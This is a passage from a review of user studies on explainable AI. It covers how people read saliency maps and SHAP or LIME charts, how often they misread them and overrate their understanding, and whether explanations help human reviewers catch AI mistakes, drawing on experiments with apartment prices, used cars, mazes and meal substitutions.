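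The dermatologists also looked longest at the images where they disagreed with the AI system. But when the system was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations. The dermatologists spent more time looking overall when they had explanations, but there is no clear evidence that the extra time went to the cases that most needed checking.

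## Experiments on how people read feature attributions

Even when a feature attribution is completely accurate, many people can't work out from it what the model is doing. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this with saliency maps in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Their 200 participants, all with university degrees, looked at line graphs and predicted whether an AI system would put each one in class A or B. Coloured highlighting marked the stretch of the line that determined the class.

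The AI system was imaginary, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would be. They drew each line from random steps, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B at a random position. The random steps produced other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to find the one that determined the class. They practised on 20 graphs, with the answer shown after each, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. One group saw the highlighting in the correct place. For the other three groups, the researchers slid it sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the correct stretch.

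| Highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Someone guessing would score about 50%. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many of the others scored close to that 50%. With 70% or 55% of the highlighting correctly placed, nobody got more than 15 right. Misplaced highlighting therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task. The difference between 100% and 85% is too uncertain to interpret, because accuracy at 85% could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 2 points higher.

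Perfect highlighting showed participants where to look, but they still had to discover that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B. Most of those who couldn't name the rule described something else, such as the overall trend of the line. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath.

Some participants predicted the model's answers well but did not correctly state its rule. Of the 23 accurate participants in the group with perfect highlighting, 12 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that an abstract line is hard to describe, so some of the other 11 may have understood more than they wrote. Forward simulation can also overstate understanding if people learn which shapes go with which answer but still have the wrong idea of the model.

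Every group had some highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether badly placed highlighting is worse than none. It can't show how well SHAP or LIME would do either, because researchers rarely know the correct explanation for a real model and can't place these methods on the same scale. The task also ruled out useful prior knowledge, which could help a fraud analyst read an explanation or lead them to guess wrongly about its gaps.

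### Strategies for reading a chart of scores

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while using charts of scores. In one task, the students used five measurements of a red wine, including its alcohol, acidity and "vinegar taint", to predict whether an AI system would label it type 1 or type 2. Some charts had *signed* scores, with bars in one colour for inputs that pushed towards type 1 and another for inputs that pushed towards type 2. Others had *unsigned* scores, which showed how strongly an input supported the prediction but not which type it favoured.

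All the students who saw signed scores ended up adding up the bars, which is a sensible way to read scores that are meant to be added together. They usually looked at the longest bar first and considered the shorter ones only when the two sides seemed close. One student noted that there was more of one colour and chose that type.

Students used unsigned scores in several ways. Some worked out from earlier wines which type each measurement pointed to, then added up the bars. One of them had concluded that low sulphates meant type 1 and high sulphates meant type 2, but decided that the other measurements outweighed the high sulphates in the current wine. Others used the scores only to decide which measurements to compare. When alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars, one student recalled an earlier wine with similar amounts of both and gave the same answer.

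A third approach was to treat the importance scores as if they were measurements of the wine. One student compared the lengths of the bars without checking the wine's actual values, and decided that a wine was type 1 if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. But the bar for vinegar taint can be long because the wine has a lot of it or because it has very little, and those two cases may point to different types.

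Other students gave up on the explanation. One relied on it at first, but predictions based on it were sometimes wrong, and by the end it "didn't really make sense" to the student. These students instead picked a few measurements that seemed to matter and ignored the rest, as people without any explanation did.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, each on one of three datasets. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the AI system's output.

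| Dataset | No explanation | Unsigned scores visible | Signed scores visible | Unsigned scores hidden after practice | Signed scores hidden after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 80% | 86% | 74% | 80% |
| Forest type | 58% | 62% | 95% | 59% | 57% |
| Wine | 61% | 65% | 84% | 69% | 67% |

On all three datasets, people who saw signed scores did significantly better than people who saw no explanation. On the forest and wine data, they also did significantly better than people who saw unsigned scores. The direction of each score was evidently worth showing, even though it added information to the chart.

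Much of this advantage came from people reading the answer off the chart. People can often work out the model's prediction by adding up the signed bars, without knowing how the model treats other cases. When the chart was hidden, accuracy with signed scores on the forest data fell from 95% to 57%, about the same as for people who had never had an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that practising with explanations led to significantly better predictions afterwards, but their tables show a significant benefit in only one of six comparisons, for unsigned scores on the wine data.

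For a reviewer who already has the model's score, adding up the bars mostly reproduces a number on the screen. The test shows that people can read signed bars as intended, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice that the model had relied on a bad reason.

### How common misreading is

The online study also estimated how many people used each strategy. The researchers wrote a small program for each strategy and found which program best matched a person's answers to 18 cases. When the screen showed unsigned scores, adding up the bars was the best match in 37% to 39% of sessions, depending on the dataset. Comparing the most important measurements was the best match in 18% to 37% of sessions, and ignoring the explanation in 22% to 35%. Treating scores as measurements was the best match in only 3% to 7%.

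The researchers inferred participants' strategies from a small number of two-way choices. Someone who switched strategy halfway through a session still received a single label. Random guessing best matched the answers of about 14% of participants, whom the researchers excluded when comparing strategies.

More importantly, the estimate of 3% to 7% applies only to people who had shown that they could read the chart. Everyone first took a tutorial on the chart and then a comprehension test with basic questions, such as which two inputs pushed the prediction towards type 2. Of the 500 people who took the test, 165 (a third) failed and never reached the main task.

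Counting everyone who failed the test as a misreader would raise the figure to between 35% and 38%. That is probably too high, because some were likely careless and might have read the chart correctly at work. The study can't give a rate for untrained readers. An employer could use a similar test to find reviewers who need more training, but the study doesn't show how many of the 165 would have passed after a second lesson.

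### Predicting new cases

Researchers can test whether people learn something general from explanations by taking the explanations away and asking about other cases. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the original 16 again with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

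In a second test, which the researchers call *counterfactual simulation*, students saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted what the model would do after some of the inputs changed. They did this first without explanations and then with them.

Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy on a table of personal data by 11 percentage points from about 71%, with a wide plausible range of about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, where LIME scored individual words, the gain was only 1 point and not statistically significant. Of the other four kinds of explanation, only comparison with a typical example had a significant benefit, and that was in the counterfactual test. Two of the study's 20 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

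The model rated the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed the rating mostly to "funny" and "moment". The edited version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "just bothers", so a reader could reasonably expect the rating to stay positive, which it did. After people saw either LIME's scores or a typical example, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

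The other review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The edit changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and turned the model's rating negative. LIME had given every word, including those three, a score close to zero and attributed nearly all of the positive rating to its baseline. A student who read the scores correctly would have expected the changes to make little difference. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

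Combining four kinds of explanation produced no clear gain on either dataset, although students gave the combination some of the highest ratings. Hase and Bansal caution that their groups were small, so they could have missed real benefits. Some students found it hard to remember what they had learned once the examples disappeared.

Later results for text were no better. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) reports a similar test of a model that picked out unusual product reviews. People already predicted the model's output well without explanations, and adding explanations did not help overall.

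### Knowing where to look in an image

Saliency maps can help when people recognise what the highlighting means. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of map on three image classifiers with 1,150 participants, 723 of whom passed the study's checks. Participants practised on images with or without maps, then predicted the classifier's output for new images shown without maps.

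The first classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After 15 practice images, people who had seen no maps predicted its output correctly 63% of the time, compared with 84% for people who had seen the best kind of map. Maps also helped people predict how a classifier would sort leaves from two plant families, a task that non-experts would find difficult. Their accuracy rose from 79% without maps to between 82% and 86% with the three most useful kinds.

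None of the maps helped with two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest this was because the highlighted areas looked so similar in both species. Readers can easily recognise a patch of snow behind a dog as a reason, but they can't tell from highlighting on an animal's ears whether the classifier uses their shape, colour or size. Maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but there were only three classifiers and it hasn't been tested directly.

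Colin and colleagues measured the faithfulness of attribution maps by removing the highlighted pixels and recording how much the classifier's score fell. The methods that did best on this measure were often among the least helpful to people. But the maps also differed in other ways, such as how detailed they looked, which could have hidden a benefit from faithfulness.

Five years later, Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighting, not its appearance. They found that large errors did matter, which qualifies the earlier result. But both studies found that people could be unable to predict the output even with an accurate map. A designer who chooses between two explanation methods on faithfulness alone could therefore pick the one less useful to reviewers.

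### Results from simulated readers

Some researchers use software in place of participants because it is cheaper and can handle thousands of cases. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained simulated readers on the personal-data task from Hase and Bansal's study. With LIME, the simulated readers predicted 94% to 100% of outputs correctly, depending on how many examples they had been trained on, while people averaged 82%. Without explanations, the simulated readers scored 82% to 89% and people 71%. The simulation ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results but greatly overstated how accurate people would be.

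Bin Rawshan and colleagues built simulated readers with limited memory, using the strategies they had seen in people. These came much closer to the human results. They then ran the simulation with up to nine inputs instead of five. As inputs were added, the simulated readers' predictions got worse without an explanation and better with signed scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test on people. It doesn't show that reviewers can cope with longer charts, because the simulated readers received the scores as numbers and never had to read the bars.

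### Overrated understanding

People are poor judges of how well they have understood an explanation. In one form of this, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people are confident that they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, and then they rate their understanding lower. One reason is that they mistake being able to name the main parts for knowing how the parts work together.

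Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people without technical training had the same illusion when they used SHAP. Participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of missed payments. Shading showed how much each piece of information had contributed to the predicted risk. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined what they had learned, both in sessions with 40 people and in a separate online study with 107.

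The format may encourage this kind of overconfidence. A person can quickly learn which inputs the model uses and whether each one raised the risk for a few borrowers, but the shading doesn't show that the same input might affect the next borrower's risk differently. Chromik and colleagues chose a model with only seven inputs to keep the task manageable, and a fuller loan application could have been harder to understand.

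Difficult questions can make even a competent person doubtful, so a fall in confidence after a test doesn't prove that the first rating was wrong. Baer and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compared people's ratings with their scores. When only 55% of the highlighting was in the right place, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group did little better than guessing. When the highlighting was perfect, 59% agreed. Ratings were weakly to moderately related to participants' accuracy in the group with perfect highlighting, and mostly unrelated in the others.

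Hase and Bansal had found a similar result in 2020. When students rated an explanation higher, they weren't measurably more likely to predict the model's next output correctly. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to find out whether reviewers understand their explanation panel.

In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people understood more with Shapley explanations than with none, but they also thought they understood more than they did. They believed they knew what to change to get a different outcome, but a test did not confirm this. They also overestimated how well they could apply what they had learned to other cases.

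*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people rated explanation formats as easiest when they understood the stated information well, even though they did badly on questions about information those formats left out. For instance, if a panel lists six inputs, a reader may think they can draw a conclusion about a seventh that isn't listed.

Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under European data-protection law, had doubts about SHAP charts. One called them "too difficult for me", and two thought they could mislead. Such doubts make it harder to predict how a particular reviewer will react, since one may trust a chart too much and another may stop looking at it.

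### Distorted readings of highlighted text

When software shades the words in a text, how important a word seems depends on more than its shade. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in stronger or weaker red. After each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so a word's shade was unrelated to its length or meaning.

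The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should have. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones, and everyone's ratings tended to rise gradually during the session.

Participants also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they mixed up what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One participant saw a full stop shaded red but rated it only 3 out of 7, because it was hard to see why a full stop would be important. This is a particular problem for reviewers, who may need to notice such strange reasons, like the word "Posting" in the religion classifier.

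Some of these effects may be reasonable. For example, people rated a word lower when other words in the sentence had stronger shades, even if its own shade was the same. A reviewer who wants to know which words mattered most needs to compare them. The lower rating is a mistake only if the reviewer treats it as an absolute amount and compares it with the rating of a word in another text.

There is also no correct rating from 1 to 7 for a given shade of red. The experiment shows that irrelevant features shift people's ratings, but it doesn't show how often people would pick the wrong word as the most important.

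Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and a different task, and in English with 60 people and scores from a real attribution method. Only the shade itself and word length had an effect in all three studies. The upward drift and the effect of sentence length appeared in two, and the effect of positive and negative words in one.

A year later, in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effects of word length and upward drift using sentences from Wikipedia. They didn't find an effect of sentence length when the shades were random. They mainly wanted to know whether the shading of one word changes how people interpret the next. In "New York", for example, a strong shade on "New" might make "York" seem more important too, because people read the two words as one name.

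With random shades, the shade of a word tended to pull the rating of the next word towards it when the two belonged together. When neighbouring words were unrelated, a word seemed less important beside a strongly shaded one. A second experiment, with SHAP scores, also found that neighbours affected ratings, but among words that belonged together the influence came from the word on the right. The analyses included 64 and 36 participants, respectively. The experiments give good reason to think that neighbouring words distort how people read the shading, but a designer couldn't yet use them to predict the direction of the distortion.

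Jacovi and colleagues question whether software should keep scoring words one at a time. Giving "New York" a single score would avoid splitting a name that people read as a unit. But it would require deciding which words belong together, and the model may not group them the same way.

### Changing how scores appear

Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections on the 60 people in their third study. One replaced the shading with a small bar above each word. All the bars had the same width and fixed scale, so a long word no longer had more colour than a short one. The bars removed the effect of word length.

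For the other correction, the researchers kept the colours and used ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker. This removed the upward drift in ratings during the session but introduced a different distortion caused by word length. Neither method fixed most of the other effects, including the influence of stronger shades elsewhere in the sentence.

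Adjusted shading also makes the colour on the screen differ from the score, so it helps only readers who have the expected bias. The adjustment was based on average ratings from crowd workers judging short reviews, and a specialist reading long case notes might need a different one. Bars are safer because they remove one cause of the distortion without altering the scores.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) noted that SHAP charts drew long bars even when every input had made only a small contribution. A fraud analyst comparing bar lengths across two purchases could mistake a trivial influence for a major one. Using the same scale for every case would prevent this, but the bars for an ordinary purchase might then be too short to compare with one another.

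The same study described a LIME user who didn't understand the ranges printed beside the inputs, such as why the same range appeared for cases in two different classes. The user understood after the researchers explained it. This suggests that some misreadings are easy to correct in person, but one user's experience is little evidence of whether such corrections last.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend tutorials that teach people to add up signed scores and warn them against common mistakes, but they didn't test this advice. All their online participants took a tutorial on how to read the chart, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the tutorial didn't teach the strategies the study later found most effective.

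Another proposal is to add text to the charts. Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, argues that even machine-learning experts have trouble interpreting SHAP charts, and suggests combining them with written explanations that users can explore. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) uses a language model to write the text. Such text could prevent a specific mistake if it gives the baseline or warns against a causal reading, but text that only repeats the chart could add reading time for no benefit, as in the redundancy effect from cognitive load theory. *ContextualSHAP* also notes that there is no standard measure of how well end users understand an explanation, so a designer who adds such text would also have to write a comprehension test.

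## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI mistakes

People who can read an explanation correctly, or predict a model's output, may still miss the model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well people could predict a model's output and spot its errors. They ran four online experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model.

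### Four experiments on apartment prices

One version of the model had two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added six more inputs, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's *coefficients*, the amounts it adds for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price after rounding. Any difference between these groups therefore came from how the screen presented the model.

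In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then moved on to twelve more without feedback. For each of these, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and both versions of the model overvalued them. Apartment 12, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million. Apartment 11, a real one-bedroom of similar size with two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000.

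People who could see how a two-input model worked were best at predicting its output. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. The two-input model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions, so they would have done better to follow it.

On apartment 12, people who saw the coefficients stayed slightly closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. On apartment 11, the two groups' estimates were about equally far from the model's prediction, but those of people who saw the coefficients were further from the actual price. On both apartments, people with any version of the model gave higher estimates than people without one.

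The other three experiments varied the set-up.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of visible coefficients on odd apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | People corrected apartment 12 less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected apartment 12 less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warning about odd layouts for half of the people | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

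The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people and found that they had not. The difference on apartment 12 grew to about a third of a standard deviation. In both experiments, people shown the visible eight-input model predicted its output least accurately, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not set out to test this pattern.

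In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. They then reviewed each apartment with their first estimate and the model's prediction shown on the screen. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the prediction. Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway. People moved about as far towards the predictions of the visible two-input model as towards those of the hidden eight-input one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no difference either.

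The fourth experiment used only the two-input model and did not ask participants to guess its output. They saw apartment 12 and another invented apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The message led people to correct the model more.

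### Overload, anchoring or trust

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was information overload, in which the coefficients distract people from the odd layout. The other was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen or given. In the first two experiments, a participant's guess at the model's output stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients could work out that the model would give a high price, so their anchor was high. People who didn't see them often guessed too low because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

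Anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment removed the guess and the difference remained. The effect of the warning fits the overload account, since people told about the layout can't overlook it. But nobody measured attention or mental effort, and three numbers seem too few to overload people. If the amount of information were the main cause, the eight-input model should have made apartment 12 harder to correct than the two-input model, but the number of inputs made no significant difference for that apartment in the first experiment.

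Distraction may be a better description. A person checking the amounts for bathrooms and floor area has no reason to look at the number of bedrooms, which the two-input model does not use.

Trust is harder to rule out as an explanation. People were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one in the first experiment, but this difference did not reappear in the second. They also didn't follow the visible model more closely on ordinary apartments, so a general increase in trust seems unlikely. The coefficients could still have persuaded people in a particular case by supplying a reason for the price, namely three bathrooms at $350,000 each. The warning would have weakened that reason too. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the comparison with the warning was also less clear (p = 0.10), so some of the effect may have remained despite the warning.

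Asking for an estimate first seems to have helped, but the third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and a different anchor on the screen. The evidence for the warning is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random within one experiment. But they knew in advance which apartments were unusual. Software that had to find unusual cases itself would miss some and wrongly flag some ordinary ones.

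These results complicate Rudin's proposal to replace explained black boxes with interpretable models. The coefficients were the model itself, so they could not misrepresent it, yet people who saw them still caught fewer mistakes. But the researchers could design the odd apartments because the coefficients showed them how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price. As in Rudin's chest X-ray example, the people who benefited had time to study the model.

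### How accuracy can rise while more mistakes get through

Even when explanations improve decisions overall, they can make a reviewer worse at catching an AI system's mistakes. In this invented example, the system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 65 |
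| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | 18 |
| Total errors | 95 | 83 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 91.7% |

With explanations, the reviewer accepts 42 more recommendations. Because most recommendations are right, 27 of the extra acceptances are correct and 15 are mistakes, so accuracy rises. But the reviewer catches 35 of the system's 100 errors instead of 50. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be 90% accurate but catch no errors. If accepting a wrong recommendation is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer does slightly better without explanations.

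Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern when 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI advising them was right 75% of the time. The simplest screen showed only the AI's overall verdict. The fullest screen added its separate verdicts from the photos alone and the specifications alone, with written reasons for all three verdicts.

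People who used the fullest screen were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who used the simplest. But they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Per 1,000 decisions, they made about 50 fewer errors in total (330 instead of 380) but accepted 20 more AI mistakes (161 instead of 141). The increase in accepted mistakes is less certain than the overall improvement, because the study's four screens didn't differ significantly on wrong advice. Everyone would have done better by accepting all of the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

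The written reasons account for only part of this. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and barely changed the share of wrong advice that people overrode, which went from 40.0% to 37.7%. The separate verdicts lowered that share more clearly, from 41.9% to 35.8%. People were more likely to accept the advice when the photo and specification verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate that the advice was right. When the two verdicts conflicted, people didn't become more careful.

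### Explanations as persuasion

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier research had made explanations look more useful than they were. In those studies, the AI system was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone scored 87%. When the system is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their score, whether or not they understand it.

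Bansal and colleagues matched the AI system's accuracy to people's. Some participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, with a system that was right 84% of the time. Others answered law-school admission questions with a system that was right 65% of the time. One group saw the system's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighting for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions. Each group had about 100 people.

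On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when the system also explained its answer. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve scores in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the system's answer tended to help people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

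Book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong, people did about five percentage points better with an explanation of its answer. Most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the system less after seeing obvious errors.

The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system's doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, because they had to know the right answer as well as doubt the system's. Explanations written by a person instead of software didn't solve this problem either.

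Newer experiments mostly have similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of a set of hard questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI system's answers. When they also saw the explanations, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on predictions, largely when those predictions were wrong.

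An explanation may also have opposing effects on the same person. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* reported that explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on an AI system, but also increased it indirectly by making the system seem more competent and shifting responsibility towards it. The indirect effect is less certain because experimenters can control who sees an explanation but not whose trust it increases.

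### Making people think first

If people accept advice because they don't engage with the explanation, a designer could make the explanation harder to ignore. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the *cognitive forcing function* from medicine. This is a step, such as a diagnostic checklist or a time-out, that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision.

Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested substitutes and explained each one by showing how much it reduced carbohydrate and how well it matched the original flavour. For a quarter of the meals, the system failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

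The plain and forcing designs gave the same kind of help. The plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one added a confidence figure when the system was unsure. The forcing designs made people decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the AI's suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people, some of whom had no AI help.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing design |
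|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI system's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI help. Overall accuracy hardly changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that the forcing designs also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. Every AI group in the forcing experiment saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a plain explanation is worse than the suggestion alone.

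People found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones, but didn't rate the task as more difficult. Across all the designs, people did worse when the AI system was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more. An organisation that chose the design its reviewers preferred could therefore end up with the one that led them to miss the most errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the system was wrong, forcing significantly helped only high scorers with the full decision, which included choosing the best substitute. On the simpler question of which ingredient to replace, it helped high and low scorers by a similar amount.

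Later results are mixed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that asking people to decide before seeing the AI system's suggestion reduced over-reliance, compared with showing the suggestion immediately. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. These methods helped least among people with a low need for cognition. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, however, people under time pressure over-relied less when they answered first. Asking people to decide first seems worth testing on a particular task, but it doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance.

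### Making mistakes cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI system's answer, or accept the answer unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They think many earlier explanations did not make checking much easier. Reading a written argument about a passage, for example, takes about as much effort as answering a question on the passage.

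Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch AI mistakes, in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI chose the correct one 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to its chosen exit. When the choice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, over-reliance was about the same with highlighting as with the answer alone. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, highlighting reduced over-reliance. Following a coloured line through a maze that size is much faster than solving it. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting also improved overall accuracy in these mazes.

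The explanation's format made a large difference. Some people got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied on the AI more than people who saw highlighting, and about as much as people who got no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer, though the group had only 15 people.

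People also over-relied on the AI less when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent. In the last study, they put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes. These results support the view that people weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain, rather than simply deferring to machines.

The maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation lets a reviewer prove the answer right or wrong by checking whether the path crosses a wall. A red bar for an address mismatch can't prove whether a purchase is fraudulent, even if the analyst reads it perfectly. It may help the analyst see where to look, but someone still has to judge whether the buyer is sending a gift or using a stolen card.

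The apartment coefficients had a similar weakness. A participant could have multiplied three bathrooms by $350,000 and confirmed that the model's arithmetic was correct, but this wouldn't have revealed the mistake, which was in what the model left out.

In a manufacturing task, domain experts who saw heat maps with the AI system's answers had a median error rate one-fifth as high as those who saw only the answers, according to *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which showing people part of the AI system's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. For some tasks, a longer explanation may be easier to check because it leaves fewer steps for the person to fill in.

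### Evidence from many studies combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

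The relative skill of the person and the system mattered much more. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the system. A reviewer who can't do the task well may therefore gain little from an explanation of how the system did it.

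A newer analysis by the same team is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, studies in which the AI system explained itself showed larger gains over people alone. This finding is exploratory, and those studies may have differed in other ways. The larger gains also don't show that people caught more AI mistakes, since people could have improved by following a more accurate system more often, as in the 1,000-recommendation example.

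Reviews seem to disagree largely because they make different comparisons. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined data from 4,589 people and compared decisions supported by explanations with unaided ones. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025), found that people did better with this support, and that the type of explanation mattered little. But this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the AI system's answer. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that did separate them and found no additional benefit from explanations. Similarly, in the experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), the AI system's predictions generally improved people's decisions, but the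 evidence that explanations improved them further was inconclusive.

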